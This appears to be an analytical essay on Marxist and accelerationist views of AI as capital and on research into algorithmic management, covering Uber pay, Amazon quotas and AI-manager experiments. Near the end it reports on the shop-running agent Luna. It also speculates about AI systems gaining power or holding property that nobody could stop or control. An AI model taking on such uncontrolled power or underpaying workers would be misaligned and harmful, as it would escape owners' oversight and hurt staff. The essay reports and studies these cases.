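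Some results do follow from Carissimo and Korecki's assumptions. Because new actions and observations keep appearing, nobody can be sure of finding the way to accumulate the most capital. Carissimo and Korecki also show how control affects entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose two pounds are each equally likely to be invested in cotton or wool. If they move independently, there are four equally likely outcomes, or two bits of entropy. If one owner always sends both to the same market, there are only two outcomes, or one bit. They think this may connect capital with life, because living things also keep entropy down. But lower entropy doesn't by itself bring something closer to being alive, since gluing two coins together also lowers the entropy of tossing them.

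Their conclusion is more modest than their title. By AI they mean machine-learning models that people train by mathematical optimization, and they say that capital is artificially intelligent to the extent that optimization directs it. They hold that an owner's ethical values, which no calculation can capture, can also direct it. A potter who works short hours for the children's sake, for example, would make capital a little less like AI. They also deny that any intention lies behind the prices that optimization produces, even where they call capital intelligent.

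### Objections and Land's replies

Benjamin Noys, the critic who gave accelerationism its name, objects to its politics. Tuomas quotes his phrase "Deleuzian Thatcherism," for a philosophy that borrows from French radicals and arrives at Margaret Thatcher's free-market program. Noys also saw accelerationism as a form of *politique du pire*, the hope that making things worse will bring about something better. This criticism applies to people who want to speed capitalism up to end it, but not to Land, who sees no difference between intensifying capitalism and destroying it and does not expect a better society to follow.

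In *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, Tyler makes the related charge that Land replaces criticism with fascination. Describing capitalism as an alien intelligence that chooses its own future makes exploitation look like a necessary stage and leaves out labor, law and colonial violence. Land's fascination does not make him wrong, because a person can welcome something that is really happening. The omissions are a more serious problem, since a history of the working day that left out the workers' campaigns and the votes in Parliament would get the causes wrong.

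Land's general reply to critics is that "the process is the critique," since capitalism overturns its own arrangements more thoroughly than any revolutionary could. But a pottery may ruin its rival by making nine-year-olds work longer hours. The rival's failure would show that it could not compete, but not whether it deserved to fail.

Tuomas finds contradictions in Land's theory. He asks how Land can know where capital is going if it has escaped human understanding. Land could answer that a beginner playing a chess champion can predict that he will lose without being able to predict the champion's moves. This answer works when we know the rules and have seen the champion win before, but nobody has a comparable record for capital. "Teleoplexy" says that only the finished intelligence could fully understand the process, which should have made Land less confident about how it ends.

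Tuomas also argues that Land reads Deleuze and Guattari selectively, keeping the loosening of old ties but neglecting the new borders and revived traditions that come with it. e-flux's *Escape Velocities* similarly complains that the innovation Land described has stalled and now produces little more than slightly better gadgets. Land treats such slowdowns as partial "inhibitions" of a process that continues underneath. The complaint about technology looks weaker now. Tuomas wrote in 2022 that the idea of a technological singularity had faded, shortly before language models revived it. His point about borders remains more convincing, and it counts against Land's view that capital dissolves everything that resists it.

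The climate could also stop the acceleration. Tuomas points to bitcoin, which Land admires as money that no one controls and which consumes enormous amounts of electricity. If growth damages the conditions for further growth, the feedback eventually turns negative. Land allows for this in one sentence of "Teleoplexy," saying that a negative result for accelerationism would be an ecological theory of the present age, but he doesn't develop that theory.

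Tuomas's simplest objection is that capital cannot circulate without human labor, so workers can still interrupt it by striking. Land's phrase "temporary host" implies that this dependence will end, and Carissimo and Korecki also think that a fully automated economy is possible. But capital has depended on workers throughout its history, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has been an artificial intelligence all along. Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff have examined whether capital could ever do without workers.

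## AI as capital's machine in Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, three media scholars from the University of Western Ontario, take the title of *Inhuman Power* (2019) from the sentence in Marx's 1844 notebooks about an inhuman power that rules over everything. They agree with Land that capital may come to need people less and less. But Land identifies capital with AI, whereas they treat AI as a kind of machine that companies build and own to make money. They also dread the outcome he celebrates and think a communist revolution could still prevent it. Their position is easier to defend than his because it doesn't require that markets think, only that machines become good enough to replace workers and that firms gain by replacing them.

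They also disagree with much of the left. According to Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020), they divide left-wing writers on AI into those who minimize it and those who maximize it. Astra Taylor, a minimizer, emphasizes the badly paid people hidden behind supposedly automatic services. Maximizers such as Srnicek and Williams expect automation to free everyone from work once society takes it out of capitalist hands. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues accept that employers use talk of automation to frighten workers, but they think Taylor underrates the machines. In Justie's interview with him, *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford answers the maximizers by arguing that companies build their commercial priorities into the design of these systems. A new owner would therefore inherit machines designed to cut wages and sell things.

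### AI as infrastructure

The book's first chapter uses Marx's idea of general conditions of production, the technologies and institutions that every business in a given time and place relies on. A Lancashire mill in 1850 needed a railway it didn't own. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues suggest that AI could become such a condition, supplying perception and reasoning as a power station supplies current. In DigiLabour's interview *Dyer-Witheford* (2019), he adds that such conditions need not be free, since railway tycoons made millions from theirs. He expects Google, Amazon, Microsoft and a few others to rent out AI that no competitor can do without. Their free software fits this plan by attracting users to their platforms and giving them a pool of programmers to recruit from.

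In 2019 it was unclear whether AI would become infrastructure on this scale, and some Marxists still doubt it. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, argues that the recent surge of investment in AI is more a response to crisis than the basis of a new way of producing. The British railways of the 1840s disappointed many of their investors but stayed in use, so AI could still become lasting infrastructure even if Timcke is right about the investment.

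### Automation outside the workplace

The second chapter discusses the "social factory," the autonomist Marxist term for the way capital organizes life in homes, schools and shops as well as at work. Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, two of the best-known autonomists, saw grounds for hope in this. They argued that people who work with knowledge and communication increasingly organize themselves, and that machines can't take over their shared creativity. They concluded that employers can only skim off what these people produce together. Dyer-Witheford admits that he once contributed to this view.

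Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff now answer that AI is moving into the same areas. A chatbot can take over a shop assistant's conversations, and the people who label data for machine learning may be training their own replacements.

Steinhoff tested the autonomists' hope among people who build AI, where it should have been most likely to hold. For his dissertation, *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (2019), he interviewed workers and managers in the industry and found that they depended on computing power controlled by a few large companies. Even OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, had adopted a for-profit model and taken Microsoft's money because its research needed so much computing. Firms were also automating AI work, using tools that select and tune models with little human help. Steinhoff concludes that the autonomists mistake "obsolescence for autonomy." His 2021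 book, *Automation & Autonomy*, argues that new technology is making capital independent of labor rather than the reverse.

His evidence is stronger on control than on obsolescence. An engineer who rents her computing from Amazon depends on capital, but the very high salaries in her field suggest that employers still found her hard to replace.

Dyer-Witheford expects a "slow tsunami" rather than a sudden collapse of employment. Jobs would disappear one industry at a time, often during recessions, and truck drivers might spend years riding along in automated convoys. He told Justie that the danger is perhaps "not so much joblessness as powerlessness." Low unemployment would therefore not refute his view, but it would count heavily against him if wages and working conditions improved over a long period while AI spread.

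### The arithmetic of full automation

If only living labor creates new value, as Marx held, companies that replace their workers are removing the source of their profit. Suppose that workers always produce as much surplus value as they receive in wages. The profit rate is this surplus divided by everything the owners lay out:

| Materials and machines | Wages | Surplus value | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
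| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The economy in the last row might make ten times as many coats as the one in the first, but in Marx's theory its coats together would still be worth only the 100 that went into making them.

Milanović, an economist who studies inequality, accepts this conclusion in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* for an economy that automates everything, but he doesn't expect automation to go that far. Jacobin published the essay in July 2026 as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*. Milanović thinks automation will increase demand for work that people do better than machines or that customers prefer a person to do, such as nursing, teaching and figure skating. Because investors move their money to wherever it earns most, profit rates even out, and automated firms receive part of the surplus that nurses and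 teachers produce.

Suppose an automated sector has 100 in machines and no wages, while a human sector has 20 in materials and 80 in wages. The human sector produces a surplus of 80. Shared over the total capital of 200, this gives both sectors a profit rate of 40 percent, twice the rate in the table's first row. As long as surplus equals wages, the profit rate equals the share of wages in all capital. If the human sector had only 20 of the 200, with 16 of it in wages, the rate would be 8 percent. Milanović's solution therefore works only if the human sector grows very large, and he gives no reason to think it must.

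Dyer-Witheford's later work also argues that technology companies' profits come partly from other people's labor. In *Diagrams of Cybernetic Circulation*, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2025) summarize their book *Cybernetic Circulation Complex* and argue that much of what the largest American technology firms do is selling, advertising and finance. In Marx's theory, these activities help owners collect surplus value but don't create it. According to Sansom (2026), in *Cole Sansom reviews Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni reject the claim that these firms' power has already taken the economy beyond capitalism.

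Milanović also argues, without relying on Marx, that a fully automated economy would have no profits because nobody would earn wages to buy its goods. A reader of his essay replied with a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. If there are no wages, total profits equal what owners invest plus what they consume. Owners who buy £60 billion of machines and £40 billion of luxuries from one another's firms make £100 billion in profit. Such an economy could stay profitable as long as the owners kept spending, even if everyone else had nothing.

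### Whether a machine could be a worker

Dyer-Witheford and colleagues consider another way profit could survive, in which machines become workers. Their third chapter is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle unfamiliar tasks in many fields. In 2019 Dyer-Witheford called this the stuff of science fiction, but that description quickly became dated.

Marx held that only humans perform labor because he thought only they imagine and plan what they make. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues reply that research on animals has weakened this distinction. They also cite AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that observers would have called creative if a person had played them. If general AI had the abilities that Marx considered distinctively human, his reason for excluding machines from labor would no longer apply.

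According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, an unsigned summary of their book, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff argue that a general AI would need a worker's social position, as well as the ability to work, to create value. Marx's wage worker is free in two senses: he owns his capacity to work, and he owns nothing else to live on. An AI would be in that position if it were legally its own master but had to sell its labor to buy electricity and computing time. Bozkurt (2023), in a review also titled *Inhuman Power*, describes this as a change from fixed capital to proletarian.

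Other Marxists disagree about which of these conditions matters. In Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), Wright argues that people have unique causal powers and that machines cannot generally act to change the level of profits. A reply in Cosmonaut, *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), objects that Marx never explained value by human creativity and even mocked the idea that labor has a "supernatural creative power." Each task that machines learn weakens Wright's argument but not the argument from social position, though the latter has an odd consequence.

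Suppose a law firm owns an AI system that each day uses £60 of electricity and computing and drafts contracts that sell for £100. On the argument from social position, the system is a machine, so the £40 profit must come from workers elsewhere. Parliament then declares the system a free person. It keeps working for the firm for a wage of £60 a day, which it spends on the same electricity and computing. By the same argument, the £40 is now surplus value that the system creates, although neither the contracts nor the firm's accounts have changed. The new law might matter a lot to the AI system, if anything matters to it, but it doesn't help explain where the £40 comes from.

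Dyer-Witheford and colleagues fear that general AI, if it became cheaper than people, would leave humanity "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital." They extend Marx's account of surplus population, the people whom machinery has put out of work, to the whole species. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* holds, by contrast, that Marx did not think capitalism could produce technological unemployment on a large scale, although the English economist David Ricardo took it seriously.

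### Two objections from mathematical economics

The table of profit rates assumes that surplus always equals wages. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio showed how much such assumptions matter. He proved that if firms adopt only techniques that cut their costs at current prices, and real wages stay fixed, the general rate of profit cannot fall once prices have adjusted.

An economy that produces only corn shows why. The old method uses 40 sacks for seed and horse feed and 40 days of labor, each paid with one sack, to grow 100 sacks. The owners spend 80 sacks and gain 20, a profit of 25 percent. A new method with more horses and fewer people grows the same 100 sacks with 60 sacks for seed and feed but only 10 days of labor. The owners now spend 70 sacks and gain 30, so their profit rate rises to 43 percent even though they have replaced three quarters of the labor.

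Counting in hours of labor, as Marx did, gives the same result. Under the old method, 40 days of labor produce 60 sacks beyond the seed and feed, so each sack contains two thirds of a day's labor. Under the new one, 10 days produce 40 sacks, so each contains a quarter of a day's labor. The worker still gets one sack but now produces its equivalent in much less time. Surplus value rises from half of wages to three times wages, which more than makes up for the smaller number of workers.

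The two mill owners in the earlier example did end up earning the same £50 on more capital. But if weaving paid less than other trades, owners would move their money elsewhere until cloth became more expensive. In Okishio's proof, the profit rate can fall after firms adopt cost-cutting techniques only if real wages rise, whereas Marx blamed the growing use of machinery itself. Some Marxists, including Andrew Kliman, reject the proof because it values old machines at today's prices instead of what firms paid for them. Using the original prices can lower the measured return on past investments, but a firm deciding whether to automate looks at what the machines cost now.

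Suppose, finally, that self-repairing machines run on corn and turn 70 sacks into 100 with no labor. The owners still make a 43 percent profit. But each sack now contains zero hours of labor, so Marx's formula divides zero by zero and the labor theory gives no profit rate. The table showed 0 percent only because its machines were built by people, rather than by other machines, and so still carried value from human labor.

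John Roemer, who edited *Analytical Marxism*, raised a different difficulty. Marx thought profit depends on exploitation, meaning that workers put in more labor than their wages contain. Under the old method, the sack of corn that pays for a day's work contains only two thirds of a day's labor. But we can also count in corn instead of labor. Growing 100 sacks takes 80, including the workers' food, so each sack requires only 0.8 of a sack, and corn is "exploited" in the same sense as labor. Roemer proved in 1982 that this holds for any basic commodity, meaning one that goes directly or indirectly into making everything else. If steel or electricity is basic, profits are positive exactly when it too is "exploited."

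A Marxist can fairly answer that workers, unlike corn, can strike and resent their treatment. This makes labor special politically and morally, and helps explain why people fought over the working day, but it doesn't make labor the sole source of profit. Roemer concluded that the injustice lies in unequal ownership of productive property, which would still be unjust if machines did all the work and their owners kept all 30 sacks.

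### Owners without workers

Without the labor theory of value, there is no reason to expect full automation to end capitalism by abolishing profit. This makes the prospect that worries Dyer-Witheford and colleagues more plausible, because owners could keep making profits with neither human nor AI workers. Such an economy would no longer be capitalist by Marx's definition, which requires wage labor, but that would not help people without an income.

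Their account of how this might happen doesn't need the labor theory either. Competition gives each firm a reason to automate when its rivals do, as in the system reading, and ownership determines who receives the output, as in the owners' reading. How far automation goes would depend on what machines can do and what they cost, which Marx's theory cannot determine.

Dyer-Witheford goes further in the interview with DigiLabour, warning that capital may become "free from the human." An automated company with human shareholders is free only from its workers. To be free from people altogether, it would also have to do without owners who make decisions. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues suggest that AI systems might take over the capitalist's role as well as the worker's, and they point to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares faster than any person could. But a fund runs such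 a program, and the fund's clients can withdraw their money. The agent reading would become much more plausible if AI systems held property themselves and reinvested the proceeds, and nobody could stop them.

Dyer-Witheford doubts that a universal basic income would be adequate, because it would leave people dependent on a capitalism with "god-like powers." The book's conclusion proposes collective ownership of AI, with workers and other subordinate groups helping to build and govern it. Dyer-Witheford himself would go further and slow economic growth so that societies relied less on AI. He doesn't explain how a country that slowed its growth would cope with competition from countries that didn't.

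## Machines that direct workers, from Marx to algorithmic management

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff worry mainly about machines that replace workers. A machine can also set a worker's next task, and Marx thought the machines of his time already did. In *Capital*'s chapter on machinery, he writes that a craftsman makes use of a tool, whereas in the factory "the machine makes use of him."

### The instrument that employs the worker

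A woman spinning wool at home could stop her wheel to look after a child. In a cotton mill of the 1840s, an engine drove hundreds of spindles out and back several times a minute, and the children who joined broken threads had to keep up. Marx calls the machine dead labor because it is the product of past work by the people who mined the iron and built it. In the factory, he writes, dead labor "dominates, and pumps dry, living labour-power."

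Marx's account of machines directing workers combines an economic claim with a technical one. The economic claim is that in any business run for profit, the owner buys tools and materials to make money from them and hires people to keep them in use. In this sense, Marx says, it is always "the instruments of labour that employ the workman," even in a workshop that has only hand tools. The technical claim is that a factory machine also sets the speed of the worker's hands. Either kind of control can exist without the other. A weaver who works at home with a merchant's yarn depends on the merchant's capital but chooses her own speed, while the members of a cooperative mill have to keep up with their looms even though they work for no one else.

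Marx had made the technical claim most strongly in the part of the *Grundrisse* that later editors named the "Fragment on Machines," where he wrote that past labor confronts living labor as "the power which rules it." But in the same pages he repeated the point from his Brussels lectures that a machine is not capital by nature, and added that machinery makes workers dependent only because they operate it for a wage.

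Marx therefore thinks that the factory's owner rules the workers, not the engine itself. In *Capital* he says that the science and the mass of labor stored in the machines make up the power of the "master," who also writes the factory's rules. The overseer's book of penalties replaces the slave driver's whip, and most of the penalties are fines that the master keeps. In 17th-century Leiden, ribbon weavers rioted against a new loom until the town council banned it. Marx thinks it took workers time and experience to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it, and to attack the terms on which an owner used his machines instead of the machines themselves.

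### General intellect and the division of labor

The "Fragment" also contains the only passage where Marx uses the English phrase "general intellect." He writes that the growth of machinery shows how far "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production." A power loom depends on what generations of weavers, metalworkers and mathematicians learned, and the mill owner pays none of them for it. Marx speculated that production would come to depend so much on this shared knowledge that hours of labor would no longer be a sensible measure of wealth, and capitalism would break down as a result.

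The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, traces the idea of the general intellect to the socialist William Thompson. In 1824 Thompson argued that knowledge can become an instrument "capable of being detached from labour and opposed to it." Marx didn't repeat the term "general intellect" or the prediction in *Capital*. Pasquinelli thinks Marx replaced the general intellect with the "collective worker," meaning all the people whose separate tasks together make the product.

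Pasquinelli argues that a new machine copies an earlier division of labor, an idea he takes from Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony had organized the calculation of mathematical tables so that most of his staff only had to add and subtract. Babbage later designed an engine to do the adding and subtracting. Someone had to break the work into simple steps before anyone could build a machine to do them.

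Babbage also saw that dividing a job makes it cheaper even without a machine. Suppose a job takes ten hours, but only two of them require a craftsman, who earns a shilling an hour. A laborer who earns threepence an hour can do the rest. If the craftsman does the whole job, the master pays 10 shillings. If the master splits it, he pays 4 shillings, 2 for the craftsman's two hours and 2 for the laborer's eight. By dividing the work, the master can also work out how much each part should cost, which gives him a standard for measuring the workers.

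Pasquinelli applied the thesis to AI in his 2023 book *The Eye of the Master*. It fits ride-hailing software fairly well, since a program now does the work of the controller in a London minicab office, who took calls, chose a driver and quoted a fare. Satellite navigation fits less well. London's black-cab drivers spend years memorizing the streets, and navigation software made that knowledge unnecessary for their competitors without anyone first dividing it into simple tasks. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, but its design doesn't necessarily copy the way writers divide their work. Marx himself allowed for exceptions. In a passage Pasquinelli quotes, he says that once invention becomes a business, engineers apply science to production directly.

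Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, now counts his thesis as one of four kinds of theory about automation. The others explain automation by workers' resistance, the wish to measure work, or the pursuit of profit, and he thinks nobody has yet combined all four well enough to explain AI. The minicab controller gave orders on behalf of the firm's owner, so where his thesis holds, software that takes over her job may also take over her place in the chain of command.

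### Signs of who is in charge

To find out who had power over her, a weaver would have had to look beyond the loom and ask who could slow the engine, what happened to people who refused to keep up, who kept the money from the extra cloth, and who could rewrite the list of fines. We can ask the same about algorithmic management, software that assigns, monitors, rates, pays or disciplines workers. If a firm's managers can override the software and change its rules, it is their instrument. If it makes choices that greatly affect workers and that nobody can effectively control, it probably holds power itself by Lazar's test. Who profits is weaker evidence of who has power, because people can profit from things they don't control, as landowners do when someone builds a railway nearby.

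Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin reviewed the earlier research in *Algorithms at Work* (2020). They found that employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending what they do, to evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and to discipline them by rewarding some and replacing others. They treat the employer as in control from the start, so their framework helps describe how software controls people but can't settle whether the software does so on its own behalf.

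Much of the reviewed research was fieldwork, which is a good way to find out how workers resist. In 2019, drivers at an airport near Washington told a local television station that they all switched off their apps just before flights landed. The software registered a shortage of cars and raised the fare, and then the drivers switched their apps back on. They could not change the system, but they had found a way to influence it, as workers under Taylor had by holding back output.

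Interviews reveal less about what the software does. Indian gig workers in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) complained that orders slowed down just as the workers neared a bonus, and believed the platform did this deliberately. It may have, but a rider who needs one more order before midnight will also notice a twenty-minute wait that he would have ignored at noon. The platform's records could show which explanation is right. The same study credits these systems with widening access to work.

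Fieldwork with couriers for the delivery company Wolt found its algorithmic management less harsh than Uber's. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, cites this line of research on "lenient" management, along with findings that surveillance made some women in gig work feel safer. If two companies use similar software but treat people differently, the difference probably comes from the companies' goals.

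### What managers report

The best figures on how common algorithmic management tools are come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 percent of managers in the United States said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include software that only records working hours. Tools that evaluate workers are much less common in the four European countries, at 35 percent, but in the United States they are as common as the other kinds of tool.

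Sixty percent of the managers who used algorithmic management tools thought the tools improved their decisions, partly because they had more autonomy in making them. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the working paper behind the OECD's summary, adds that many also reported greater job satisfaction. These managers do not seem to feel that software has taken their power away. But 27 percent said they could not easily follow the software's logic, and 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong. A manager in that position may be passing on orders from whoever configured the software.

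Workers seem to have some influence over whether firms buy such tools. In every country surveyed except the United States, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers at firms without the tools gave for not having them. The survey didn't ask workers, and managers may be the wrong people to ask whether a tool treats workers fairly.

### The pay of Uber drivers in the UK

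Researchers can use pay records to check what drivers and companies say. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had used data protection law to obtain their records from Uber. Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed 25 percent of the fare. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

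Whether the drivers are well paid depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip until the passenger gets out. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting for a request, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Average pay from 2020 to 2024, before fuel, insurance and other costs, was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's.

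Drivers can earn less for each hour on the road while their hourly pay, as Uber defines it, stays the same. Suppose passengers in a town want 200 trips an hour, and each trip takes half an hour and pays the driver £10. With 120 drivers on the road, each earns about £16.67 an hour. With 160, each earns £12.50. Uber's definition gives £20 an hour in both cases because it leaves out waiting time, and the company's total bill for drivers stays at £2,000 an hour. Uber therefore has little reason to limit the number of drivers, and some reason to want more, since passengers then wait less. In most months after the change, the drivers in the study spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

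After adjusting for inflation, Binns and colleagues found that average hourly pay by the tribunal's definition fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more, and the group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger fall than the one among all drivers, but their reported averages show a smaller one, so it is clearer that pay fell than by how much.

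Uber had maintained that its cut was stable, and the data partly support this, since its average share of a fare was still 25 percent. But Binns and colleagues found that it took a larger share of expensive trips, so its income could rise while its average share per trip stayed the same. For example, a fixed cut of 25 percent on a £10 trip and a £40 trip gives the company £12.50. If it takes 10 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second, its average cut is still 25 percent, but it gets £17. Uber's average take for each hour a driver spent on trips, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after the change.

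Drivers also said they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. A model trained on 2021 explained 84 percent of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 did far worse on 2023 than guessing the average. But a model trained on 2017 explained 79 percent of the variation in 2023, so some of the failure may come from changes in Uber's records around 2022. A model trained on 2023 predicted 2024 well, so drivers might eventually be able to learn the new pattern.

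Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. Drivers told them that Uber had recruited heavily, and more drivers would mean more waiting under any pricing system. The 258 drivers in the study had also volunteered through an organization that campaigns for gig workers, and they are a tiny fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers.

The evidence is much clearer on who can change the rules. Uber introduced the new pricing, removed passengers' fares from drivers' earnings reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Drivers can refuse a trip, but several suspected that the software offered less work to people who did. The records don't show whether somebody at Uber decided to take a larger share of the fare on expensive trips or a program selected this because it was profitable. Either way, Uber could return to a fixed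 percentage at any time, so by Lazar's test the power belongs to Uber.

### Pace and injuries in warehouses

In many warehouses, software calculates each worker's speed and compares it with a target. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the fine, saying it had no fixed quotas and judged workers against the performance of the rest of their site.

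A standard of that kind can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose a hundred people pick 200 items an hour on average, and the software reports the slowest five to a manager every week. If the average rises to 220, it still reports five. A worker who picks faster is less likely to be reported but makes the others more likely to be. The pressure is like the competition among mills and bakeries, except that a manager chose this rule and could replace it with a fixed number that everyone can reach.

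It is harder to establish whether the pace injures people. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. They also described an internal Amazon study that had linked speed to injuries, and said the company had not adopted its recommendations. Amazon rejected the report and said a second internal team had found the study's method invalid. Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because some may report minor injuries more fully than others.

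Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran avoided this difficulty by comparing Amazon warehouses. Warehouses with robots had about two-fifths fewer severe injuries than those without, but about three-quarters more minor ones. Robots that bring shelves to workers spare them long walks and some heavy lifting, but workers who stand in one place can make the same movement many more times an hour. The company sets the target that determines how much of the saved effort becomes rest and how much becomes extra output.

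### Experiments with automated managers

Bingnan Bai and colleagues ran an experiment with the Chinese company Alibaba to separate the effect of the software from everything else that changes with it. In a warehouse where people collect goods from lists, a machine handed the lists to some workers and a person handed them to others, but the same rule determined both sets of lists. Workers who dealt with the machine considered the process fairer and collected goods about a sixth faster. Since the assignments were no different, these workers were responding to the belief that an algorithm had made them. The firm clearly benefited, and the workers may have too, if they had felt that human supervisors had favorites.

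Aruna Ranganathan and Alan Benson found that the effect of measuring workers' output depends on the job. When an Indian garment factory began to measure each person's output electronically, productivity rose among people doing simple work, who treated the numbers as a game, but fell among people doing complex work that the numbers measured badly.

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when software also decides pay. They recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating determined a bonus. Some players had a human manager, some had a human manager advised by an AI system, and the rest had one of two AI systems as their manager.

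| Manager | Beginner (0 cents) | Intermediate (20 cents) | Advanced (50 cents) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with advice from the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI that followed rules about progress | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on people's ratings of videos | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based system paid about 40 percent less than the human managers, almost entirely because it rarely rated anyone as advanced. Its workers did not rate their treatment as less fair on average, and their motivation did not measurably fall. The harsher system reduced both fairness ratings and motivation. Dong and colleagues conclude that an impersonal manager can underpay people without provoking the resentment that would restrain a human manager.

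That may be right, but the evidence on motivation is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect of the rule-based system on motivation was −0.07, with a margin of error from −0.20 to 0.05. The harsher system's estimated effect was −0.14, which falls within that range, so the experiment can't rule out that the rule-based system reduced motivation just as much. The players also could not talk to one another, and nobody depended on the bonus for a living. Workers who learned that colleagues under a human manager earned 11 cents more might be less calm about it.

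Dong and colleagues built both AI systems from human judgments, and nobody designed either one to save money, yet both paid less than the human managers did. This may be a small case of software producing results its makers did not intend. An employer who found the same thing could correct the ratings or keep the savings, but keeping them would make the pay cut his decision from then on.

### AI agents that hire and supervise

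A gift shop in San Francisco is a clear recent case of an AI agent directing people. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, opened it in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. The Indian Express article *AI hiring humans?* reports that Luna had job advertisements online within minutes. It interviewed applicants by phone and offered work to about half of them. Some applicants did not know they were talking to a machine.

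In August Andon Labs announced that an AI boss, Luna, had fired a human employee for what the company believed was the first time. According to The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before and then lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal but offered a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative, according to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*. People at the company made the decision and told the worker. In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs calls this a single event in which "we had to remind her to act."

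Andon Labs also holds the lease, employs the staff on guaranteed pay and reviews Luna's messages to them. The company says that, "for now," "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026).

Within those limits, Luna makes decisions about people. A post in its name, *On Running a Real Business*, claims that it changes work schedules without human approval and turns to "the Board" when it gets stuck. A log of its decisions would be stronger evidence than this account, but reports from the shop suggest that it has this freedom and uses it leniently. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, drawing on The New York Times, says that Luna approved every request for time off, even when the shop had to close as a result. One employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." The business had lost $62,000.

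The company's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Willison (2026) repeats the company's account of an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The baristas started displaying Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame."

Luna meets one part of Lazar's test that the market did not, because it could have recommended the final warning instead. But Andon Labs effectively controls what happens to the staff, so the company still holds the power over them. That power might pass to the agent without anyone deciding to hand it over. An owner with 500 such shops could not read all the messages. He could still reverse any dismissal, but he would rarely hear of one in time, so in practice the staff would deal only with the agent.

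In all the cases for which we have evidence, people still own the software and can change its rules, so the evidence supports the view that managers and owners hold power through the software, not that the software itself holds power. This mostly agrees with the owners' reading, but it doesn't refute the system reading, because a study of one company's workers can't show how much competition limited the company's choices. If Uber raised drivers' pay and lost its passengers to a cheaper app, controlling its software would have given it little freedom. Testing this would require data from competing companies before and after one of them changed its rules.

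### Where the law places responsibility

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2, 2026, treats the software as the platform's instrument. It covers companies such as Uber that organize work through an app. These companies must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and must check the effects of those systems at least every two years with workers' representatives involved. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. Warehouse workers whose targets are set by software get none of these rights unless they work through a platform. The OECD notes an ongoing debate about wider European legislation.

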